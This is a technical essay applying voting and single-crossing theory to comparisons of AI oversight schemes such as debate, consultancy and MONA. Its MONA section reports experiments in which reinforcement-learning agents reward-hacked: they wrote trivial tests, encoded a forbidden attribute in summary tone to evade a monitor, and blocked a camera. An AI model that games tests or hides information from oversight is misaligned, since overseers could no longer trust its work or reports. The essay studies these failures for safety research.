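Let $f$ and $g$ be the gaps between two schemes on two pathways, with positive numbers favouring scheme $x$. Suppose each gap changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. Then $\alpha f + \beta g$ also changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, for all non-negative weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if and only if $f$ and $g$ satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. This condition requires that, at any setting where $f$ is positive and $g$ is negative, the ratio $-g/f$ is at least as high as at every later setting. The same must hold with $f$ and $g$ exchanged.

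In settings where $f$ favours $x$ and $g$ counts against it, scheme $x$ is ahead overall when $-g/f$ is less than $\alpha/\beta$. If $-g/f$ never rises, it can drop below $\alpha/\beta$ only once, and $x$ then stays ahead. If it rises between two settings, the designer can choose weights that put $\alpha/\beta$ between the two values, so that $x$ is ahead in the first setting and behind in the second.

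For A and B in the delay example, the benefit gap in A's favour is 4, 2 and 2, and the harm gap against it is 3, 4 and 1, so the ratio of harm to benefit is 0.75, 2 and 0.5. A leads when the ratio is below 1, which happens at the first and last delays. The comparison therefore reverses twice, even if the delays are ordered from longest to shortest, because the ratio still rises and then falls. For A and C the ratios are 0.6, 1.33 and 2. These only rise, so A and C reverse at most once, whatever weights the designer gives to benefit and harm. B and C also reverse at most once, because both gaps move in C's favour or stay the same as the delay grows.

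The condition covers every possible weighting, so a pair can fail it and still reverse at most once for the weights a designer uses. Suppose harm counts $w$ times as much as benefit. A and B reverse twice only if $w$ is between 0.5 and 1.33, and the three schemes form a cycle only if $w$ is between 0.75 and 1.33. If $w$ is 1.5, the majority ranking is B-C-A. A designer who is sure that harm matters at least 1.5 times as much as benefit will therefore not get a cycle in this example.

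When more than two pathways matter, the condition has to hold for every pair of them. With four pathways, that means six checks for each pair of schemes. None can safely be skipped. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, $s^2+1$ satisfies the condition with both $s^3$ and $e^{-s}$, but $s^3$ and $e^{-s}$ do not satisfy it with each other.

The likelihood-ratio result follows from the same condition if we treat each value of $Z$ as a pathway. In the judge example, poor judges contribute a loss of 2 times their probability, and good judges contribute a gain of 3 times theirs. The ratio of loss to gain is 4 under weak oversight, 0.67 under moderate oversight and 0.11 under strong oversight. A likelihood-ratio shift makes every such ratio fall. When benefit and harm have separate pathways, no such rule keeps the ratio moving in one direction, so the designer has to argue case by case that it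 does.

### When schemes can be mixed

A designer can mix schemes. For example, an AI company could use debate for 40% of its tasks and question answering for the rest, and the mixture's score would be the weighted average of the two schemes' scores. If every such mixture counts as an option, the scores have to meet a stricter condition, which *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022) characterizes exactly.

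Their counterexample shows that single crossing among the original schemes does not guarantee single crossing once schemes can be mixed. Let the parameter $\theta$ run from −1 to 1, and let three schemes score $0$, $\theta^2 + \tfrac12$ and $2$. The third is always best and the first is always worst, so no pair ever reverses. An equal mixture of the first and third scores 1 at every setting. The second scheme's lead over this mixture is $\theta^2 - \tfrac12$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = -1$, −0.5 at $\theta = 0$ and 0.5 at $\theta = 1$, so this comparison reverses twice.

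Mixing can also create a cycle. Kartik and colleagues credit Richard Zeckhauser with pointing out in 1969 that majority voting can cycle over lotteries even when it does not cycle over certain outcomes. Here is an example with four options at three settings:

| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on every task | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B on every task | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| C on every task | 1 | 2 | 3 |
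| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three settings rank these options in the same order. If the designer uses A on 5% of tasks and leaves the rest undone, the scores are 3, 1 and 2. Using B on 20% of tasks scores 2, 3 and 1, and using C on every task scores 1, 2 and 3. These are the same scores as in the delay example, so the three options form a cycle. The damage is limited because using A on every task still beats all three.

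The theorem states that no two options, mixed or unmixed, reverse more than once if and only if the scores have the form

$$s_x(t) = g_1(x)f_1(t) + g_2(x)f_2(t) + h(t),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ each change sign at most once and are "ratio ordered". The term $h(t)$ is the same for every scheme, so it never affects a comparison. Apart from that term, two numbers, $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$, describe each scheme completely, and the parameter determines only how much each number counts.

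Ratio ordering means that $f_1(t)f_2(t') \le f_1(t')f_2(t)$ whenever $t < t'$, or that the opposite inequality always holds. The definition also has a clause for borderline cases. When $f_2$ is always positive, ratio ordering means that $f_1/f_2$ is either nondecreasing or nonincreasing in $t$.

We can see geometrically why this is the right condition. The pair $(f_1(t), f_2(t))$ can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Ratio ordering makes the arrow turn in only one direction as $t$ rises, and by no more than half a turn. The gap between any two options is a weighted sum of $f_1$ and $f_2$, so its sign depends on which side of a line through the origin the arrow is on. An arrow that turns one way by at most half a turn can cross such a line only once. The weights can be negative, because one option may have less of some quality than another. Quah and Strulovici's condition covers only nonnegative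 weights, so it is not enough here.

The original oversight example has the required form. Its score is benefit minus $(1-t)$ times harm, so benefit and harm are the two numbers, with $f_1(t) = 1$ and $f_2(t) = -(1-t)$. The designer can therefore mix question answering, short-horizon approval training and long-horizon outcome training in any proportions without causing a second reversal. Kartik and colleagues show that the median result covers all these mixtures too.

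If the parameter has a lowest and a highest value, the form means that, after a suitable rescaling, the scores at each setting are a weighted average of the scores at the two extremes, and the weight on the higher extreme never falls as $t$ rises. This covers any trade-off between two qualities whose balance shifts in only one direction. Each quality can be a combination of many others, as long as the parameter does not change how they combine.

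The form is restrictive because it allows only two such qualities. If three pathways respond to the parameter in ways that no formula reduces to two, then some weighted sum of the three gaps is zero at a low and a high setting but not at one in between, and a small change to the weights produces two reversals. Four schemes and three settings are therefore enough for a test. Subtracting one scheme's scores from those of the other three gives a three-by-three table, and if its determinant is not zero, the scores cannot have the required form. For the four options in the table above, subtracting the scores for no deployment gives a determinant of 1,800.

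Even with a simple score, a comparison can reverse more than once. Suppose each scheme is tuned to a particular level of oversight $x$, and its score is $-|x-t|^k$ for some positive $k$, so the score falls as the actual level $t$ moves away from $x$. Kartik and colleagues show that this score has the required form only when $k = 2$. In that case $-(x-t)^2 = 2tx - x^2 - t^2$, and the two numbers are $x$ and $x^2$. When $k = 1$, the score depends on plain distance, and some comparisons between mixtures reverse more than once.

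A designer choosing one scheme from a short list doesn't need the theorem, because only the pairs on the list have to reverse at most once. But a comparison between two unmixed schemes can also reverse more than once when the scores combine results from several periods. Benthall and Lujan include a variable for discounting in their causal models, so a designer could vary how much later results count. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, one scheme yields benefits of 1, 0 and 6 over three periods and another yields 0, 5 and 0. A benefit in period $t$ is multiplied by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor, so the totals are $\delta + 6\delta^3$ and $5\delta^2$. The second scheme is better only when $\delta$ is between one third and one half. At $\delta = 0.3$ the first scheme leads by 0.462 to 0.45, at 0.4 it trails by 0.784 to 0.8, and at 0.6 it leads again by 1.896 to 1.8.

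## What experiments and collections of rankings show

A designer needs measurements to learn how often a real pair of schemes changes order, because the arrows and signs of a diagram don't determine this. Few experiments vary one condition and compare several schemes on the same tasks. In those experiments, most pairs reverse order once or not at all, but often too few conditions were tested to rule out a second reversal. Evidence about how often cycles occur comes from other sources, mainly random rankings, elections and benchmarks for AI models.

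### Two diagrams tested in three environments

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses both causal influence diagrams and experiments to compare ordinary reinforcement learning and a scheme called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). These resemble, respectively, long-horizon outcome training and short-horizon approval training in the earlier oversight example.

An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise its total reward over the rest of the episode. A MONA agent maximises only

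$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Any foresight comes from the overseer, not from the rewards that later steps bring. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early actions to set up an undesired way of earning reward later.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, each action leads to a state, each state leads to the next, and every state has an arrow to a reward that the agent maximises. In MONA's diagram the states still follow one another, but the only utility nodes for action $a_i$ are the immediate reward and the approval at step $i$. Theorem 3.1 applies the path test to both diagrams. An ordinary agent taking action $a_i$ has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. A MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r_i^I$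 and $r_i^A$ but none on later states or rewards. The second half of the theorem is more secure, because the path test is conclusive only when it rules out an incentive. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives approval.

In one of the experiments' three environments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

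In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA reached about this level. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, because the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

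The last environment is a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The ordinary agent blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in, while the MONA agent pushes in one.

MONA did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three environments by the designers' standard, but worse by the reward used in training. The ranking did not reverse between environments on either score, but the researchers built these environments to bring out multi-step reward hacking, so they included no setting that favoured the ordinary agent. They expect ordinary reinforcement learning to do better where the reward is accurate, as in the board game Go, where it can find good moves that no human overseer would have approved in advance. If the parameter were the accuracy of the reward,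 the ranking would therefore probably reverse once, but the experiments did not test settings with an accurate reward.

Even a double reversal could not have produced a cycle here, because a cycle needs at least three schemes, no matter how many times two schemes change order.

### Varying the approval and the planning horizon

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also based approval on the result of a trial run instead of the overseer's opinion. In the trial run, a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. In a diagram, the trial run adds a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval.

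The paper lists six ways to construct approval, each depending more on real outcomes than the one before. The last bases approval on the actual result of the whole episode, which makes MONA identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA's advantage should therefore shrink along this scale until the two schemes tie. The researchers tested only two points on the scale, and how the two schemes rank is known for certain only at the ends.

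The grid world allows more than two schemes because the agent can plan any number of steps ahead, from one (MONA) to the full episode of 50. Each planning horizon can count as a scheme, and each level of error in the approval can count as a setting. With accurate approval, the agent did what the designers wanted at a horizon of one. With less accurate approval, agents with short horizons failed to finish the task more often, and doing well required planning further ahead. Long horizons made reward hacking more likely at every level of error. These results fit a single-peaked pattern when the horizons are ordered by length, and the peak moves towards longer horizons as the approval gets less accurate. However, the researchers did not rank the horizons or test for this pattern.

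They constructed a three-step problem that breaks single-peakedness. An agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path with the highest possible total, 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead gets 91 again. The middle horizon does worse than the horizons on either side, so a family that includes this problem is not single-peaked when horizons are ordered by length.

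Agents without approval in the grid world needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they hacked the reward less than agents with very inaccurate approval. Which of these two schemes ranks higher may therefore depend on whether the designer's score gives more weight to finishing the task or to avoiding the hack.

### Debate under stronger and weaker judges

Experiments on debate compare more schemes, though without causal diagrams. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where judges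 could see all the relevant information, and found smaller gains from debate.

Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the models that argue and found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Debate therefore got better as the models became more persuasive while consultancy got worse, so their ranking can reverse at most once.

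Judges also differ in strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model argued and a weaker one judged. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. In consultancy, the proposer argues alone and always for its own answer. The table shows how many tasks each judge could solve alone, and debate's lead in a measure of how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones.

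| Task | Judge | Solved alone | Debate's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |

On code, debate improves relative to consultancy as the judge gets stronger, and their ranking reverses once. But the arguing model changes along with the judge, so the three pairings of judge and arguing model do not form a one-parameter family.

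Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's ability predicted this less well. On code, gpt-oss-20B checked answers in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in 16–31% when there was one. If the settings are ordered by the critic's advantage over the judge, gpt-oss-20B comes first and Qwen3-4B second. Debate's lead is then 1.4, −0.2 and at least 14 points, which gives two reversals instead of one.

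Neither reversal is reliable, because the two small gaps could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the 1.4-point lead became a 1.6-point deficit, which could also be due to chance. Suppose two schemes are equally good at five settings, and measurement error decides which one scores higher at each. Only 10 of the 32 equally likely patterns of wins contain at most one reversal, so a designer who treated every gap as real would reject single crossing 69% of the time. It's safer to treat such small gaps as ties, although ties within a setting weaken some of the guarantees.

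The same study tested shorter versions of both schemes that left out the rebuttals. In the three pairings where debate helped, full debate and the version with only opening statements led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. If a designer ranked these two versions as separate schemes, their order would depend mostly on chance.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares three schemes across judges of different strength. In disagreement resolution, two models work together to work out why their answers differ. In debate, they argue against each other. In double consultancy, the judge sees both answers and explanations, but the models do not interact. The researchers used only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weak judges did better with disagreement resolution,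 while debate worked better with stronger judges, which suggests that the ranking of these two schemes reverses once as judges get stronger.

These conditions do not produce a majority cycle. The two interactive schemes, disagreement resolution and debate, generally beat double consultancy, with an exception on one dataset for one pair of models. Each scheme in a cycle of three must win one of its two comparisons, but double consultancy loses both. The majority ranking is disagreement resolution first, debate second and double consultancy third. A designer who expects to use only strong judges should not rely on this ranking, because the weaker judges outvote the strong ones.

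*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes an experiment that could produce a larger table of rankings. It uses 100 mathematics questions and four kinds of scheme: unaided judging, one-sided argument, consultancy and debate. Varying the number of rounds and who speaks first gives ten versions, and varying the models and tools gives five kinds of arguing agent. But only one model serves as the judge, so the experiment cannot show what happens as judges get stronger.

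Results for AI judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI judges did not correct themselves in this way. A family that uses AI judges for the low settings of judge strength and people for the high ones would therefore vary more than strength.

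### How often random rankings produce a cycle

If three schemes are equally good and their scores differ only because of independent measurement errors of the same size, all six rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call the assumption of equally likely rankings impartial culture and use it as a baseline for how often cycles occur.

With three settings there are $6^3 = 216$ possible profiles. A cycle occurs only when the settings have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, or the three rankings of the opposite cycle. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the settings in six ways, which makes 12 profiles, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%. With five settings, the probability is 540/7,776, or about 6.9%.

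As the number of settings grows, the probability approaches a limit of about 8.8%. Scheme A beats B in half the rankings and C in half, but these results are correlated. A is either above both or below both in four of the six rankings, which gives a correlation of $4/6 - 2/6 = 1/3$. With many settings, the margins are approximately normal, and the probability that A wins both comparisons is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.304.$$

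Any of the three schemes could beat both of the others, so the probability that one of them does is about 0.912. The probability of a cycle is therefore about 0.088.

More schemes make cycles much more common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies impartial culture to people who rank a language model's responses. For $n$ responses, it gives a lower bound on the probability of a cycle of the form

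$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This does not mean that no response wins. The cycle can lie entirely among the responses near the bottom. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) opens with the more serious problem, in which every candidate loses to some other candidate. With three schemes, an odd number of settings and no ties, the two problems are the same, but with four or more a cycle can exist below a clear winner.

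Random rankings are a poor model of a family of causal diagrams, because a small change in oversight strength or feedback delay often leaves most comparisons between schemes unchanged. They are a better model of schemes that are too close to tell apart. If the scores of three schemes differ by less than the measurement error, a cycle among them is not evidence that their strengths are really cyclic.

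### Profiles that are nearly single-peaked

When a natural line of schemes fits most but not all of a family's settings, the share that fit does not determine whether a majority cycle is possible. Suppose 50 settings rank the schemes A-B-C, 50 rank them B-C-A and one ranks them C-A-B. Every setting but the last is single-peaked on the line A, B, C, yet the majority relation is a cycle.

Such cases need a precise balance and are uncommon in simulations. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, discuss a 1969 study in which Richard Niemi drew rankings of three options at random and varied the share that were single-peaked on one line. The majority relation was transitive more often when this share was larger and, for any fixed share, when there were more voters.

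Feld and Grofman explain this by cancelling opposite rankings, as in the exact test for a triple. When the other rankings are random, they tend to cancel one another in large groups, so the remaining single-peaked rankings determine the result. With three options, about two thirds of random rankings are single-peaked on any given line. When the share of single-peaked rankings is higher than this, the probability of a transitive majority approaches one as the number of voters grows.

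They also argue that a small group of voters who share the same ranking can determine the majority ranking if everyone else votes at random. The group must still be large enough to outweigh chance. Among 1,000 random voters, the typical margin between two options is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ votes. A group of 100 will nearly always decide the result, but a group of ten will have little effect.

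This reasoning does not carry over to a family of diagrams with one parameter, because the settings are not random draws and adding more of them does not make unusual rankings cancel out. Suppose the ranking is A-B-C over the first third of the parameter's range, B-C-A over the second and C-A-B over the last. Thirty evenly spaced settings give each ranking ten votes, and every comparison in the cycle is decided by 20 to 10. With 3,000 settings, the margins are 2,000 to 1,000. As the grid gets finer, each ranking's share of the votes approaches its share of the range, so if those shares produce a cycle, the cycle remains.

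### Elections, races and cities

Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. Feld and Grofman report that observers of many kinds of collective decisions have seen very few cycles, but note that some may go undetected.

One reason for transitive majorities in human elections may be that voters see the options in a similar way. If the news media present candidates on a line from left to right, Feld and Grofman argue, even a slight tendency for voters to see them that way can be enough for a transitive majority in a large electorate. Parameter settings aren't influenced by media, but the same causal mechanisms can make their rankings similar. A designer has to check that in each case, so human elections are weak evidence of how often majority rankings of alignment schemes would cycle.

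Collections in which the voters are not people are a closer comparison. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats each race, week or criterion as a voter. For example, a Formula 1 race ranks drivers, and an indicator such as pollution ranks cities. Each election in the main analysis has 15 candidates.

The city indicators often conflict. For example, big cities tend to have good access to health care but also more pollution. Of the 105 pairs of cities in each election, two indicators disagreed on an average of 49, close to the 52.5 expected from random rankings. On average, 104.9 pairs had at least one indicator favoring each city. The boxing rankings, where the voters are different dates, had an average of 11.4 disputed pairs. A designer can therefore expect more agreement from one score measured under several conditions than from several scores that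 measure competing goals.

In some of these collections, the voters have a natural order, much as the values of a parameter do. Except in Formula 1 and the Tour de France, rankings closer together in time were more alike. In sports such as boxing and tennis, this is partly because each official ranking depends on earlier results. Nearby values of a parameter may give similar rankings even without such a link. But similarity between neighbours does not guarantee single crossing, because a comparison can change gradually in one direction and later change back.

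### Metrics and tasks as voters

Benchmarks are the large collections of rankings most similar to a table of alignment schemes, because they rank AI systems. The main experiment by Gordienko and colleagues used 23 language models, 57 subjects and six metrics. Four metrics measured accuracy in slightly different ways, and the other two measured running time and output length.

The majority relation was transitive more often than under random rankings. For three models and three metrics, it was transitive in 98.3% of cases, compared with 94.4% under random rankings. For nine models and three metrics, the rates were 80.0% and 14.2%. The gap shows that the rankings have much structure, but much of it comes from using several metrics to measure nearly the same thing. The next table shows results for sets of three metrics.

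| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

When two of three voters have the same ranking, that ranking is the majority ranking, whatever the third voter prefers. Two accuracy metrics usually agree closely enough to have this effect. The overall rate of about 94% therefore overstates how often metrics with different goals produce a coherent ranking. A designer can cause the same effect by accident, for example by testing three levels of weak oversight that give identical rankings and two levels of strong oversight that differ.

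Gordienko and colleagues also analysed two collections of results for classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. PMLB ranks six classifiers by accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and OpenML ranks seven by accuracy, training time and running time. The figures below for the language models use accuracy, time and length.

| Collection | Profiles | One of three conditions holds | Transitive majority | One system beats all others |
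|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The three conditions are single-peakedness, group separability and near-agreement, in which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of systems. When all three failed, the majority ranking was still transitive in 45% of the profiles for language models, 74% for PMLB and 47% for OpenML, so their failure is weak evidence of a cycle.

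The researchers left out value restriction because they considered it hard to interpret for benchmarks. With three voters and no ties, however, their results still show how often it holds. If a triple violates value restriction, each voter must hold a different one of the three rankings in a cyclic pattern, so the majority ranking is cyclic. Value restriction therefore holds in exactly the profiles with a transitive majority, including half of those from OpenML. With more voters, the majority can be transitive even when value restriction fails, because some rankings can outvote others.

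Transitive majority rankings can also change when the test questions change. The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions in the 3,825 language-model profiles that had a transitive majority. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. A designer choosing one scheme can therefore have more confidence in the winner than in the order below it.

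Tasks, like metrics, can serve as the voters in a majority ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to at least tie with every rival, assuming that training on a task makes the model best at it. Suppose there are 57 tasks and the model does at least as well as one rival on 25 of them. It needs 29, so the developer must train it on four tasks where the rival is ahead. With several rivals, the chosen tasks must together make up the shortfall against each one. An alignment scheme tuned to a few of the designer's settings could gain in the same way without improving in any other setting.

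These benchmark results cannot give the probability of a cycle for a family of causal diagrams, because metrics and tasks are not values of a single parameter and none of the benchmarks compares ways of training or overseeing an AI. If a cycle appears, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first whether one system beats all the others. If none does, the designer can take the smallest group of systems that each beat every system outside it, then choose from that group by the application's priorities. In OpenML, 19 datasets had no overall winner, and for 18 of them this group excluded at least one of the seven classifiers.

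## Whether the guarantee survives a second parameter

Single crossing rules out cycles when one quantity varies from setting to setting. But a designer who is unsure how reliably an overseer will catch misbehaviour is usually also unsure how late feedback will arrive or how skilled the judges will be. Once two quantities vary independently, majority rule can produce a cycle even if every score is linear.

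### Three linear scores that form a cycle

Let $x$ be the strength of oversight and $y$ the speed of feedback, each measured relative to the level the designer expects, so both can be negative. Scheme A scores $x$, B scores $y$ and C scores $-x-y$. Adding $x+y$ to all three scores makes them easier to interpret without changing any ranking. A then scores $2x+y$ and relies mainly on oversight, B scores $x+2y$ and relies mainly on feedback, and C relies on neither and always scores 0.

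| Setting $(x, y)$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | A-B-C |
| $(-2, 2)$ | −2 | 2 | 0 | B-C-A |
| $(0, -2)$ | 0 | −2 | 2 | C-A-B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Scores that are linear in one parameter can never produce a majority cycle, because two different straight lines meet at most once, which makes the settings single-crossing. Settings on any straight line in the two-parameter plane are also single-crossing. The three settings in the table form a triangle, so none lies between the other two.

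More parameters allow more rankings. Elkind and colleagues note that any profile of $m$ schemes can arise if schemes and settings are points in $m-1$ dimensions and each setting ranks the schemes from closest to farthest. As with one parameter, ranking by squared distance is equivalent to ranking by linear scores, because the only nonlinear term is the same for every scheme. Two parameters are therefore enough to produce every possible profile of three schemes.

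Adding a second line of schemes doesn't help either. The natural two-dimensional version of single-peakedness rules out ranking $b$ below both $a$ and $c$ only if $b$ lies between them on both lines. Elkind and colleagues prove that up to four schemes can be ordered on two lines so that no scheme lies between the same two others on both, in which case the condition rules out no rankings. With three lines, this is possible for up to 16 schemes.

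### When the options fill a space

The best-known theorems about majority rule in several dimensions instead concern infinitely many options that vary along several dimensions, such as possible government budgets. A designer faces this situation when schemes can be mixed. Dividing tasks among A, B and C gives a triangle of possible mixtures, and each setting acts as a voter over the whole triangle.

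In the example, an equal mixture scores 0 at all three settings. A mixture of 30% A, 50% B and 20% C scores 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so it beats the equal mixture by two votes to one. Every other mixture also loses to some mixture.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an option can be unbeaten only if voters' preferences balance around it. He assumed that each voter's utility is differentiable, so that at any point it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the number of voters is odd and exactly one of them considers a point ideal, that point can be unbeaten only if the other voters form pairs whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A small change in one voter's preferences is usually enough to upset this balance. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the result to a continuum of voters.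 In that setting, a point can be unbeaten only if, for every cone of directions, as many voters want to move into that cone as into the opposite one.

In *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, Kramer (1973) studied conditions that, like those in the earlier sections, exclude some rankings. He assumed that the options fill an open convex region of at least two dimensions, and that utilities are smooth and quasi-concave, which means that the options a voter likes at least as much as any given one form a convex set. All such conditions, including value restriction, fail on the region if there is a point where three voters have gradients of which no two are parallel and none is a positive combination of the other two. The gradients in the example, $(2,0)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, meet this description.

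In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that when no option is unbeaten and voters judge options by their distance from an ideal point, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Norman Schofield proved a version for differentiable utilities in 1978 and gave conditions under which the chain can be a continuous path of small changes. (Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs.) In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumed only that utilities are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the agenda can then reach virtually any option, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

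These results are less serious for a short list of schemes than they sound. McKelvey's and Schofield's chains pass through intermediate options that a list of three does not contain. Plott's condition concerns small moves away from a point, and one of three fixed schemes can beat the other two without meeting it. Kramer's theorem implies that some three options in the region violate value restriction, but they need not be the designer's three. Three schemes can still form a cycle, though, as A, B and C do.

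If the designer can adjust the mixture freely, the theorems are much more relevant. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) reports that some political scientists concluded from them that "anything can happen" under majority rule, while others were less worried, partly because agendas move outcomes towards the centre of the space much more easily than away from it. Still, a designer who wants to use majority rule has good reason to fix the list of mixtures before comparing any of them.

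Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Each setting can agree with at most two of the three wins in a cycle of three, so the wins cannot all have the support of more than two thirds of the settings. For $m$ schemes, requiring more than $(m-1)/m$ of the settings rules out all cycles, however many parameters vary. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, studied a family of rules with such thresholds. The drawback is that a higher threshold can leave more pairs unranked. In the example, every win has exactly two thirds of the votes, so a designer who requires more cannot rank any two of A, B and C. With ten schemes, the threshold is 90%.

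### Settings balanced around a centre

Jean-Michel Grandmont's work on intermediate preferences offers a way to keep simple majority rule. His condition on rankings extends directly to several parameters. It requires that if X ranks above Y at two settings, it also does at every setting on the straight line between them. Linear scores satisfy this condition, but the condition alone does not prevent cycles, as the example shows, so Grandmont added another on how the settings are distributed.

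The simplest case has one central setting, with the others in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. Suppose the centre ranks X above Y. The two settings in a pair cannot both rank Y above X, because the centre lies between them and would then rank Y above X too. So at least one setting in each pair agrees with the centre, and together with the centre these settings form a majority. The majority ranking is therefore the ranking at the centre.

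Grandmont's actual condition is slightly weaker. It requires a point such that every line through it has at least half the settings on each side, counting those on the line. No such point exists for the three settings that produced the cycle.

A complete grid with evenly spaced levels has the required balance if each parameter has an odd number of levels. The table shows the rankings for the same three schemes on a grid centred at $(1, 0)$.

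| | $x = -2$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 3$ | B-C-A | B-A-C | A-B-C |
| $y = 0$ | C-B-A | A-B-C | A-B-C |
| $y = -3$ | C-A-B | C-A-B | A-C-B |

All six possible rankings occur, so the grid fails value restriction. Still, A beats B by six votes to three, and A and B each beat C by five to four, so the majority ranking is A-B-C, the same as at the centre.

The guarantee can fail if the designer doesn't use the whole grid. Suppose the designer leaves out the two corners on the right because very strong oversight rarely comes with unusually fast or slow feedback. Seven settings remain, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by four votes to three. Giving likely settings extra votes can also create a cycle.

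### What the scores must look like

Grandmont's argument also restricts the scores. Kartik and Kleiner (2025) study a closely related restriction in *Convex Choice*. Scores have convex choice if, for any list of options, the settings where a given option is uniquely best form a convex set. They show that this is almost the same as requiring a straight boundary, for each pair of options, between the settings that favour one and those that favour the other. The boundary's direction can differ from pair to pair.

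Some natural scores pass this test. If each scheme suits a particular combination of oversight and feedback, and its score falls with the ordinary distance from that combination, all the boundaries are straight. If the score instead falls with the sum of the differences in oversight and feedback, some boundaries can bend. Kartik and Kleiner prove that, among distance measures of this kind, only ordinary distance and versions that weight or tilt the axes guarantee straight boundaries.

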